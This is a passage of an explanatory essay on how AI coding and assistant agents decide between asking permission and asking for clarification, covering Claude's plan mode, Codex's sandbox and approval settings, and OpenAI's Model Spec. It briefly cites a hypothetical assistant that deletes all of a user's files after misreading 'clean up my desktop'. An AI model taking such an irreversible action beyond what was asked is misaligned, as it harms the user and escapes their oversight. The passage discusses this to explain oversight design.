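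In plan mode, Claude reads files, asks questions and proposes a plan. The program blocks changes to the user's code until the user approves the plan, except in some sessions that allow the user to bypass permissions. A similar plan for the sales report might include the line "Period: 1 July to 30 September", which the manager could correct before work started. The program enforces the approval step, but the model decides what to include.

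OpenAI describes two layers of control in Codex. The sandbox sets what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy sets when it must ask. Users can choose whether Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set, asks only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, or never asks for approval.

The *Model Spec* is a written protocol that OpenAI trains into the weights. The October 2025 edition tells models to look for missing information in the context or trusted sources before asking, and to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, and offer to correct the answer. If a user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband, it should ask what they have in mind. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow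 the guidelines, so training a model on a written rule doesn't guarantee that the rule will be followed, as putting it in the program can.

### Permission and clarification

The two sides often have different decisions in mind. An agent asks "Fiscal or calendar quarters?" to learn what the manager wants, and "May I send this to the board?" to get permission. Codex could write the report using calendar quarters inside its sandbox without triggering an approval request. The manager could then approve sending it without noticing that it covers the wrong months. An agent might also know which report the manager wants and still need permission to send it.

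The need for guarantees and the question of authority are good reasons for rules about when an agent must ask permission. They are weaker reasons for rules about when it must ask for clarification, because a program can recognize an outgoing email much more reliably than an ambiguous phrase. Most of the training experiments concern clarification, so their success wouldn't show that a model should approve its own actions.

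OpenAI's guidelines make staying within an agreed "scope of autonomy" a root-level rule, which neither users nor developers can override, but the advice on clarifying questions is only a guideline, which context can override even without an explicit instruction.

The decisions overlap when a misunderstanding could lead to an irreversible action. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. If the assistant first asked for permission and listed the files, a user who read the list would see the misunderstanding.

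The *Model Spec* describes a way to handle both decisions together for complex tasks. Before booking a business trip, the assistant proposes the dates, the hotel area, a budget of $4,000 and a deadline, and asks whether they are right. The guidelines call for recording the agreed scope in fields such as the maximum cost and the permitted tools, so that the platform can enforce them. The model uses what it has learned to decide which uncertainties to raise, and the surrounding program can then enforce the user's answers.
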